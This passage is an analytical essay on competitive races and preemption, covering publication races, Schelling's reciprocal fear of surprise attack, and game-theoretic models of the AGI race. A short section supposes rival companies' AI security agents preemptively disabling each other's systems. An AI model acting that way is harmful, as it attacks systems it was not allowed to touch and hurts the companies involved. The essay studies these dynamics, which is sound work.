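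The economists Catherine Bobtcheff, Jérôme Bolte and Thomas Mariotti modeled publication races in *Researcher's Dilemma* (2017). Each researcher has a breakthrough in private and then decides how long to develop the idea before publishing it. Waiting improves the work, but a rival who has had the same idea may publish first. Hill and Stein's model of scientific competition also lets scientists choose whether to start a project. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work and do it worst.

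A simple version shows how much depends on what the loser gets. Suppose that after *m* months a project has quality 1 − e^(−*m*/6), so that it improves quickly at first and then slowly. Delay reduces the reward by 2 percent a month, and a rival finishes at a rate of 10 percent a month. A scientist who comes second loses a share *L* of the reward. The best time to publish is the *m* that maximizes

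(1 − e^(−*m*/6)) × e^(−0.02*m*) × [1 − *L*(1 − e^(−0.1*m*))].

| Share lost by coming second | Best time to publish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None, or no rival | 13.4 months | 0.89 |
| 21% | 11.7 months | 0.86 |
| 59% | 8.0 months | 0.74 |
| Everything | 5.2 months | 0.58 |

The two middle rows use Hill and Stein's figures for the actual citation penalty among structural biologists and the larger one they expected. The other numbers are illustrative. In this example, a scientist who judged the penalty accurately would give up little quality, and one who expected the larger penalty would give up more than four times as much.

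Protein structures are useful for testing such predictions because their quality can be measured. As Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, the public archive records each structure's resolution and how well it fits the experimental data. It also records when scientists collected their data, which shows who was working on the same protein at the same time. The model fits the earlier finding that scientists finish the most promising structures faster but at lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures produced since the archive began in 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

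Rewarding priority also has benefits because it gives scientists a reason to solve important problems quickly and share what they find, as the sociologist Robert Merton argued. Some journals have tried to keep those benefits while reducing the penalty for coming second. Tiokhin and Derex describe how *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* introduced "scoop protection", which lets researchers publish findings identical to those already published in the same journal. In the example above, scoop protection would reduce *L* and lengthen the time a scientist should spend on the work.

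### When a short search is efficient

A short search can be sensible, because looking takes time, each further look usually adds less than the one before, and the prize may disappear. Some people also search too much when they have no rival. *Rivals reloaded* (McCaughey, Ziegler and Fiedler, 2024) studied a task in which earlier participants had gathered far more information than was worthwhile, and had kept doing so despite various attempts to change their behavior. Facing a fast computer rival made people search much less, and part of the change lasted after the rival was gone. Watching a teammate who searched briefly had a similar effect, so people can learn to stop sooner without competing.

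Competition made the students' guesses in the tile game less accurate, but Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that it reduced their earnings per minute, so the students may not have lost much by hurrying either. An agent rewarded for speed can do well for itself while giving answers that others should trust less.

Frey makes the most detailed case for short searches. For each participant, Frey calculated the number of draws that minimized the time spent per point of expected reward. In the kind environment, solitary players took an average of 12.5 draws more than this number. In all three environments, players with a rival came much closer to their own best number, which was often only two draws. One reason is that drawing took longer with a rival, since each player had to wait for the other.

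But this measure favors haste. Minimizing time per point makes sense for someone who can start another choice as soon as they finish one. Frey's participants had only eight choices, so a player who cared about the total reward might have taken another minute to avoid losing several points. For an agent making one irreversible choice, the value of another look matters more than its average reward per minute.

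Whether a short search is good enough also depends on whether the options hide rare disasters, which a short search is unlikely to reveal. If disasters happened in one case out of twenty, an agent that looked four times would still see four good outcomes 81 percent of the time, so it could not easily tell this environment from one with no disasters. To know that it can safely stop after four looks, the agent needs other information, such as records of similar actions or an earlier search made without a rival.

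## Striking first out of fear of being struck

In the races so far, each agent wanted something only the first mover could have. Two agents can also push each other into acting too early when neither wants anything the other has. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, described this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In Schelling's example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. Knowing this, the householder has a reason to shoot before the burglar does.

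Political scientists call a related problem the security dilemma. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbors less safe, so they arm too, and all of them end up worse off. As Fearon (1997) recounts in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Robert Jervis argued that wars become more likely when attacking is easy and effective.

An attack is preemptive if the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike, and preventive if it responds to a slower threat, usually an enemy that is growing stronger. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the standard example of preemption, and Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi nuclear reactor at Osirak as a classic case of prevention. The political scientist Jack Levy adds that preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want it now to avoid a worse one later. If both sides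 could credibly promise to hold fire for a month, a preemptor would have no reason to attack that month, but a preventer still might, because the enemy would be stronger by the end of it.

### How likely an attack has to be

Suppose two agents can each strike or hold back.

| Payoff to an agent | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds back | 10 | −20 |
| Agent strikes | 6 | −10 |

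If the rival strikes with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 10 − 30*q*, and striking is worth 6(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 6 − 16*q*. Striking is worth more when 14*q* > 4, so an agent should strike once it thinks the probability that its rival will strike is above 4/14, or about 29 percent.

This number comes from Schelling's general formula. An agent loses 4 by striking a rival that would have held back, because it gets 6 instead of 10. It loses 10 by holding back against a rival that strikes. Striking is therefore worthwhile when the odds of an attack are above 4 to 10, which can be true even when the agent thinks its rival will probably hold back.

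Schelling expected each side's fear to increase the other's, but found that this does not happen when the risks are known. Suppose everyone knows that each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake, whatever it decides. That is below the 29 percent threshold for striking first, so neither side should strike on purpose. Each can see that the other has reached the same conclusion, so the risk of being attacked stays at 20 percent.

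Now suppose one side's chance of a mistake is 30 percent. The other side should then strike. The first side knows this, so it strikes too, and both get −10. The slightly larger risk makes war certain where peace had been probable, without any gradual escalation.

### How a small danger can grow

Fear can spiral when it changes the chance of a mistake. A householder facing a burglar might shoot from nerves, and become more nervous on seeing that the burglar is nervous. Schelling also described a spiral that doesn't depend on emotion. A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and making it more sensitive reduces the first error but increases the second. A country that fears attack makes its system more sensitive, so it becomes more likely to attack by mistake. Its enemy then has more to fear and does the same.

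Suppose each side's chance of striking by mistake is 5 percent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 10 percent. If the share is 80 percent instead of half, they settle at 25 percent. With a share of 85 percent, they would settle at 33 percent, which is high enough for both sides to strike deliberately.

Fear can also spread among agents with perfect judgment and no faulty alarms, if they don't know each other's preferences. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows this for two players who must decide whether to build weapons. The same reasoning can be applied to the example above. Suppose striking lowers an agent's payoff by an amount *c*, which only that agent knows and which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 12. The agent's payoff is then 11 − *c* if it strikes alone and −5 − *c* if it and its rival strike at the same time. For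 the agent in the table, *c* is 5.

Only 8 percent of agents have a cost below 1. These agents are hostile, meaning they prefer to strike even if their rival is certain to hold back. Any other agent should strike if the chance of being struck is above (*c* − 1)/14. For an agent with a cost of 2, that threshold is about 7 percent, so the 8 percent chance that its rival is hostile is enough to make it strike. This raises the chance of being struck, which gives agents with slightly higher costs a reason to strike as well.

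| Step in the reasoning | Agents that strike | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile agents only | cost below 1.0 | 8% |
| 1 | cost below 2.2 | 18% |
| 2 | cost below 3.5 | 29% |
| 3 | cost below 5.1 | 43% |
| 4 | cost below 7.0 | 58% |
| 5 | cost below 9.1 | 76% |
| 6 | cost below 11.7 | 97% |
| 7 | all | 100% |

The agent from the first table joins at step 3, when the share of agents that would already strike has just passed its cutoff. Each agent can work through all the steps in advance, so none has to see another move. All of them then strike, although 92 percent would prefer peace.

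Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chain reaches everyone, however rare hostile players are, if

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*.

Here *F*(*c*) is the share of players with a cost of *c* or less, and *d* is how much striking reduces a player's loss when its rival strikes, not counting the player's cost. In the example *d* is 15, the difference between −20 and −5. The share *c*/12 is always at least *c*/15, so the condition holds.

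The chain depends on having enough agents between the hostile and the peaceful. If 8 percent were hostile and all the others had a cost of exactly 5, the chain would stop immediately, because 8 percent is well below 29 percent. Great uncertainty about a rival's preferences can therefore be more dangerous than a known small chance that it is hostile.

Peace can also fail when agents have the same preferences but slightly different information. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008), two groups each get a very accurate but private estimate of how much peace is worth, so neither can be sure how the other sees the situation. When the groups are equally armed, peace survives only if a group loses more by attacking a peaceful rival than it gains by attacking an aggressive one. In the first table, the loss is 4 and the gain is 10, so peace fails even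 when the estimates are almost perfect. Peace could survive if both groups knew exactly what it was worth, since neither gains by attacking a peaceful rival.

### What makes it safer to hold back

Schelling concluded that an agent may benefit from protecting its enemy against surprise. Suppose an alarm catches half of all attacks, and a warned agent strikes at the same moment as its attacker, so that both get −10. If only the agent's rival has the alarm, the agent gets −2 on average from trying to strike alone, and its cutoff rises from 29 to 55 percent. If only the agent has the alarm, its cutoff rises to 44 percent. If both have alarms, each has a cutoff of 71 percent, although this ignores possible false alarms. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for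 them.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel point out that more destructive weapons make attacking less profitable but also make it worse to be caught unprepared. In their model, very destructive weapons such as nuclear bombs tend to deter attacks, while weapons such as semi-automatic guns can make peace harder to keep. Unequal strength can help keep the peace, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side gains little by striking first. But the weaker side still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive.

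Fear sometimes makes an agent back down. If the payoff from a mutual strike in the example were −30 instead of −10, an agent certain of being attacked would do better not to strike and get −20. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that one side's aggression encourages the other's only when the losses from conflict are fairly small and the first-mover advantage is large. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. As attacking gets easier, the states' welfare first falls and then rises, though they do best when attacking is hard.

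Talking can help even if nobody can enforce a promise, and even though every player has a reason to sound peaceful because it wants its rival to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which the most peaceful and the most aggressive players call themselves doves, while those in between call themselves hawks. When two hawks meet, neither arms, because a player that calls itself a hawk reveals that it is not among the most aggressive. When a hawk meets a dove, both arm. When two doves meet, the peaceful ones take the risk of not arming. They are willing to do so because the group excludes the players in between, who would have armed out of fear of the aggressive few and so made everyone else afraid.

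If hostile players are rare enough, such talk reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. A hostile player can still lie, and Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler's 1935 naval accord with Britain, which he did not intend to respect. They also warn that talk cannot fix a faulty warning system, and that their result does not apply when the advantage of striking first is large.

### How often wars begin this way

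Preemptive wars are rarer than these models might suggest. RAND reports that the political scientist Dan Reiter, in work published in 1995, found only three since 1815: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The First World War may not count, because some scholars think the great powers went to war in 1914 mainly to honor their alliances.

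Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, gets a much higher figure by counting preemptive and preventive wars together. Lindley's best estimate is that they made up 29 percent, or about 23, of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997. Lindley identified them mostly by looking for states that were content with the existing order but attacked one that wanted to change it. The databases do not record how imminent the threat was, so they cannot be used to separate the two types. Three wars would be about 4 percent of the 79.

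A count of wars leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. Reiter attributes the low number of preemptive wars to leaders recognizing the pressure to strike first and using diplomacy to avoid wars they don't want. The political consequences of attacking first can also deter them. RAND says this is why Israel decided not to preempt Egypt in October 1973, despite the considerable military advantage. The low count is good evidence that governments usually manage the pressure. To learn how strong the pressure is, researchers would need to know how often such crises arise and how many come close to war.

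Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, replies that there have been more preemptive wars than Reiter allows, and that they were devastating and could happen again. In 1914, German planners thought they had to defeat France before Russia could mobilize. European armies almost universally believed that attackers had the advantage, despite how well barbed wire and machine guns had served defenders in recent wars. The war proved them wrong. If preemption helped start it, the generals were hurrying to gain an advantage they had greatly overestimated.

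Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objects that preemptive motives alone are not a coherent explanation of war, because two rivals that would both lose by fighting should be able to negotiate a settlement they both prefer. Chassang and Padro i Miquel summarize his argument as saying that rational states that can bargain will fight only if they have private information, cannot divide what they are fighting over, or cannot commit to an agreement. Their own model includes private information and a lack of commitment.

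Governments that launch preventive attacks often misjudge what a rival is doing. *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (Reiter, 2006) reviews attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs and finds that several hit programs that were dormant or nowhere near producing a weapon. The attackers had far longer to gather evidence than a government would have if it believed an attack was imminent. Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel destroyed, was badly suited to making plutonium for a bomb. After the attack, Saddam Hussein increased the people and money in Iraq's nuclear program more than fifteenfold.

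### What a few minutes can buy

On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint air defense command of the United States and Canada, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the alert against data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. They judged the warning false within minutes, but fighter planes had already taken off.

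The extra minutes let the officers consult a second source. A calculation shows how much that can matter. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is attacking. Its alarm detects 99 percent of real attacks and goes off 1 percent of the time when there is none. If the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack jumps to

(0.05 × 0.99)/(0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 84 percent.

That is far above the 29 percent cutoff, so an agent that had to decide immediately should strike. If it has time to check a second, equally accurate sensor whose errors are unrelated to the first's, and that sensor detects nothing, the chance falls back to 5 percent. Checking the same faulty computer twice would not lower the chance in this way.

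An agent can take time to check a warning only if the delay won't leave it defenseless. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, warned that in a crisis the Soviets might be tempted to destroy American bombers based near the Soviet Union. Both countries eventually built nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, partly by putting missiles in submarines and hardened silos. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flash.

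### Which premises apply to software agents

The same problem could arise between two AI agents that run security for rival companies, if each could disable the other's systems. Speed would make it worse, because an agent might have less than a second to decide whether an odd message was an attack. In 1914, diplomats had more than a month between the assassination in Sarajevo and the outbreak of general war. Reiter's reassuring count covers governments that had time to talk, so it is weak evidence about how agents without that time would behave.

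Agents may also know very little about each other's aims. Unfamiliar agents from many developers could have a wide range of preferences, which lets fear spread from a few hostile agents to the rest. Copies of one model would probably differ less in what they want, but they could still get different information about the same event, and that is enough to make peace fail in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model.

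One possible advantage of software over states is that others may be able to inspect an agent's code or its record of past actions. Baliga and Sjöström show that fear cannot spread through the whole population if one side's preferences are common knowledge, so inspecting just one of the two agents could be enough. But the rival would have to understand what it found, and the inspected agent would have to know that the rival understood. Reading a large language model's code does not reveal when it would strike. A long record of restraint is easier to interpret, but it may not show how the agent would act in a new kind of crisis, or how a new version of it would act.

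The other advantage is that operators can often restore software from a backup. Suppose backups reduced the loss from being struck first from 20 to 13 in the original example, and changed nothing else. An agent that held back against an attacker would then lose only 3 more than one that struck, and its cutoff would rise from 29 to 57 percent. This would also satisfy Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition for peace, because the 4 lost by striking a peaceful rival would now exceed the 3 lost by holding back against an attacker. Backups would not help if a strike did damage outside the agent's own systems, such as by publishing stolen data.

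## Races in which one actor's failure harms everyone

In the free-test example, a large enough loss stopped both agents from rushing, because whichever agent acted bore all of it. Some failures would hurt rivals as much as the agent that caused them. A trading agent might crash a market that its competitors also depend on, or a laboratory might start an epidemic. The prospect of a shared disaster may make every agent more careful, depending on what each expects its rivals to do.

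### The free test with a shared loss

Suppose both agents now lose 12 from a failure, whichever of them acted, and nothing else changes. If both wait for the test, each still expects 3. An agent that rushes alone still expects 1.2, but its rival expects −4.8, because it has a 40 percent chance of the loss and no chance of the gain. If both rush, each has half the chance of the gain it would have if it rushed alone but the same 40 percent chance of the loss, so each expects −1.8.

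| Expected payoff to an agent | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 3 | −4.8 |
| Agent rushes | 1.2 | −1.8 |

It is still an equilibrium for both agents to wait or for both to rush. But an agent should now rush if it thinks its rival is more than 37.5 percent likely to do so, compared with 75 percent when the loss was private. Waiting no longer protects an agent from its rival's failure, so it has less to lose by rushing.

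Rushing improves an agent's expected share of the gain by 3 whatever its rival does. It also adds an expected harm of 0.4*L*, where *L* is the size of the loss, but only if the rival would have waited. If the rival is going to rush anyway, someone will take the untested action and the danger is the same. So when the rival rushes with probability *p*, rushing pays if 3 > 0.4*L*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to

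*p* > 1 − 7.5/*L*.

| Size of the loss | Rush if the rival is this likely to rush: private loss | Shared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | always rush | always rush |
| 10 | over 50% | over 25% |
| 12 | over 75% | over 37.5% |
| 75 | never rush | over 90% |
| 750 | never rush | over 99% |

A larger shared loss therefore restrains an agent only if it thinks its rival might wait. An agent that is certain its rival will rush gains 3 by rushing too, however large the loss is. Small differences in information can also undermine the equilibrium in which both agents wait, as they did between the armed groups in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model. By their test, waiting is secure only if the loss is above 15.

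Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave an early model of such a race, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI and choose how much safety to give up. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's precautions, on a scale from 0 to 1, are the probability that its AI works. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of

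*μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Here *n* is the number of teams, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *μ*. The "enmity" *e* measures how bad it is to lose, from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds losing as bad as the disaster. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If *e* is 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

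If the disaster were worse and the prize unchanged, losing would seem mild by comparison. This is equivalent to lowering *e*, so in this model a bad enough disaster does restrain the race. A team considers that cutting its precautions adds to the danger in every case where it would have won anyway.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) concludes that when players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology, a high degree of recklessness persists if the technology gives the most reckless developer a strong advantage. This holds even if every player fears being wiped out much more than it values winning.

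### Why the size of the disaster might not matter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when rivals act. The paper is about the race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all important work.

In the model, the first of two players to deploy pays a cost *I* and ends the race. With probability *π* the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the loser gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. The probability *π* rises with the time spent on safety research. The expected payoffs are

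leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

As with rent equalization, someone deploys once leading is worth as much as following. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same for both players, so it cancels out of the comparison. They deploy when *V* reaches

*I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if *V* is at least [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*], which does depend on *D*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The table gives an example in which deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing.

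| Cost of the disaster to each player | Value at which a player deploys | Value at which the leader breaks even | Value at which the two together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Suppose the system is worth 20 and a disaster is worth −100 to each player. A player expects −14 if it deploys and −20 if its rival does, so it deploys. Both would get zero if neither deployed, but the player doesn't include that outcome in its comparison. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back survives, so a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike. Tan argues that holding back in the AGI race only lets the rival deploy.

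The cancellation also requires the rival's system to be exactly as safe as the player's own. If a player thinks its own system is safer, *D* returns to the calculation, multiplied by the difference in safety. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it means that a worse disaster would speed the race up. In the example, a player that gave its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent would be willing to deploy even if the system were worth nothing.

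The same formula can also give players a reason to slow down. Suppose the rival would need another year to deploy, and safety research in that year would cut the risk from 20 percent to 10. A player that held back would then expect −10, compared with −14 from deploying now, and a larger *D* would widen the gap. The size of the disaster is irrelevant only if holding back does not reduce the risk.

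### Whether the rival is certain to go ahead

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treat the rival's behavior as a choice. Two countries each pick a baseline path to AGI or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If they pick the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c*.

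Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x* whatever the other country does, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before the shared cost *c* is subtracted. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.2, the gain is 24. If *c* is only 10, each country does better by accelerating either way, but both would be better off if neither did, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the paper's title.

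If *c* is 40, a country gets 60 when both countries stay on the baseline path and 44 when it accelerates alone, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But if its rival accelerates, it gets 20 by accelerating too and −4 by holding back. Mutual acceleration is therefore also an equilibrium, and the gain of 24 from matching the rival stays the same however large *c* becomes.

Tan's cancellation is thus correct for a rival that is certain to go ahead. If the rival has a probability *p* of accelerating, a country should hold back when

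*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/(1 − *p*).

In the example, *c* must exceed 48 if the rival is 50 percent likely to accelerate, and 480 if the rival is 95 percent likely to. Some value of *c* is large enough unless the rival is certain to accelerate.

Tan replies that the paper by Abraham and colleagues describes choices made before the race begins, and that once the race is under way, the rival's acceleration is the default. That may describe some races well, but Tan assumes it rather than deriving it from the model. Tan notes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. The cancellation effect would explain this, but so would the governments not believing the warnings.

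Some evidence also suggests that developers' plans depend on each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such remarks do not bind the companies, but if they are sincere, these companies are in the situation with two equilibria.

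Other researchers also think shared danger can support restraint. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which rational states would prefer to cooperate if they could rely on each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The actors in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) can build a safer but less capable version of a technology, or wait until they understand it better. Waiting may let a laggard overtake the leader, but it also brings knowledge that Tan's players never gain.

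This disagreement affects what to expect from a warning shot, a limited disaster that reveals how bad a larger one could be. Tan predicts that a warning shot would not slow the race, because a higher estimate of *D* does not change the deployment threshold. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which restraint is stable, but only if each country believed that the other had learned the same lesson.

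Differences in timing may explain why some of these results conflict. Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and both countries do better in the meantime by holding back than by accelerating, each can deter the other by threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain to carry it out. An agreement reached early could therefore fail near the end of the race, which is the stage that Tan models.

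Both models also assume that two reckless racers are no more dangerous than one, a limitation that Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that both agents in the free-test example could act, and each had an independent 40 percent chance of causing the disaster. If one was certain to rush, the other would raise the overall chance from 40 to 64 percent by rushing too. For any loss above 12.5, that added risk would outweigh the gain of 3, even for an agent sure that its rival would rush. If both agents had the same flaw and so failed in the same cases, the second would add no danger.

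### When racers can stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms developing a technology. Either firm can stop for good at any time. A firm's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. The risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits forever depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. This risk ends only when both firms have stopped.

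A firm that continues development a little longer raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It should stop once the yearly percentage gain no longer exceeds the yearly risk. Suppose each year of development increases a firm's profits by 3 percent by enlarging the market, and by another 5 percent by taking customers from an equally advanced rival. The risk of disaster starts at 1 percent a year and grows at a rate of 20 percent a year. Two equally advanced firms would want to stop after 10.4 years, when the risk reached 8 percent. A firm whose rival never started would have fewer customers left to take, so it would stop after 8.9 years, at a risk of 5.9 percent.

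Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race in every equilibrium goes at least as far as a monopolist would take the technology, and no further than a firm would take it if it treated its rival's technology as frozen at the current level. In the example, a firm is worse off continuing past year 10.4 even if its rival has already stopped. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops then, its rival will see this and stop too.

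Greater danger shortens this race. If the risk started at 2 percent instead of 1, the upper limit would fall from 10.4 years to 6.9. But the firms still take large risks. By year 10.4 they would have run a 30 percent chance of disaster, and even the monopolist would have run a 22 percent chance by the time it stopped. They ignore the harm to everyone else because a disaster costs them only their own profits.

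A firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped racing. The first to stop then falls behind while the danger continues, and if the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, with time measured in years, continued racing would bring disaster after one year on average. If both firms stopped now, each would keep profits worth 10 times its current annual profit. Each would get only 1.18 times its current annual profit if both kept racing, and a firm that stopped while its rival never did would get 0.74 times. A firm therefore loses little by stopping first compared with what it gains if its rival notices and follows. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice a stop, so slow detection alone poses little threat in this example.

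If each firm can quickly detect that the other has stopped, they will not race forever. Each would still like to keep going until it sees the other stop, as in wars of attrition between two firms in a small market. The resulting delay is short, because a firm gains little by outlasting a rival that will soon notice when the firm itself stops.

### How much trust it takes

Doubt about whether the rival will ever stop does more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be of a type that never stops. Their formulas give these results for the same example, with an average delay of two years.

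| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What two willing firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither ever stops |
| 9% to 17% | Both may stop immediately, or neither may ever stop |
| Above 17% | Endless racing becomes less likely as trust rises |

At even odds, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4 percent. Tan's players are at the opposite extreme, where nobody expects the rival to stop. Surprisingly little trust is enough to move firms away from that extreme, but the thresholds are low partly because disaster is close and safe profits last a long time in this example.

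A firm that trusts its rival is also still at risk if that rival never stops. If each firm has an even chance of being this type, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the two is, and disaster then follows whatever the other does. The thresholds show when willing firms will try to stop, not when disaster will be avoided.

### What people did in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a risky race. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main regressions. Participants played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, the race had a 20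 percent chance of ending each round. The leader won 100 units, while a typical round paid one or two.

Every Unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything. For someone who always chose Unsafe, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that their separately measured attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, the effect sizes suggest somewhat more Unsafe play, but the difference was not significant in the main regressions, and a caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

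The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Two players who always chose Safe would tie and split the prize, but if one of them chose Unsafe once in a nine-round race, that player would win all of it. That choice carried a 10 percent chance of a setback if the maximum was 90 percent and about 7 percent if the maximum was 60, and either risk was worth taking for an extra 50 units.

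The other findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The clearest is that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just done so. But in a regression that gave each pair its own baseline, the effect was less than half as large as in the comparable main regression, and only marginally significant (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout.

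The evidence that falling behind leads people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being behind significantly predicted an Unsafe choice in only one of Fernández Domingos and Han's four main regressions that included race position (*p* = 0.048), and only when both players had just chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate had the opposite sign.

The experiment also can't show whether the risk of a shared disaster restrains people, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A version in which one player's failure wiped out both players' earnings would come closer to testing this. If the cancellation argument describes real behavior, the size of the shared loss should affect the choices of people who expect their opponent to choose Safe, but not those of people who expect Unsafe.

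### Liability, prize-sharing and transparency

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is a liability that only the player who deploys would pay, so that it no longer cancels out. In the earlier example, where a disaster costs each player 100, a liability of 200 would raise the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the value at which the two players together break even. In general, the liability has to be 2*D*, because the player who deploys must account for the harm to both.

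Nobody could collect the liability payment after a global catastrophe, so players would have to post the money in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller liability would still help. Tan suggests the rule as a target for serious but survivable disasters.

The sums might not have to be so large. A liability of only 30 would stop a player from deploying a system worth 20, because it has to outweigh what the player gains by going first, which doesn't depend on the size of the disaster. Also, in Tan's formula a player pays the liability only if the system fails, whereas the proposal would take the collateral from anyone who deploys without independent safety certification, whether or not the system fails. Losing 40 for certain would deter a player as much as a 20 percent chance of losing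 200.

The other remedy is to share the prize. To raise the deployment threshold to 62.5, the loser would need 40 percent of the prize with a disaster cost of 100, and 49 percent with a cost of 1,000. An equal split would remove the advantage of going first. Even a smaller share can help when the rival's behavior is uncertain. In the free-test example with a shared loss of 12, if the loser received a quarter of the gain, an agent should rush only if its rival was more than 69 percent likely to rush, up from 37.5 percent without sharing.

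A prize-sharing agreement is useful only if the winner honors it. Tan expects the first developer of AGI to dominate its rivals economically and militarily. If that happens, probably no one could force the winner to share. Such agreements look more practical for companies that would remain subject to courts after winning.

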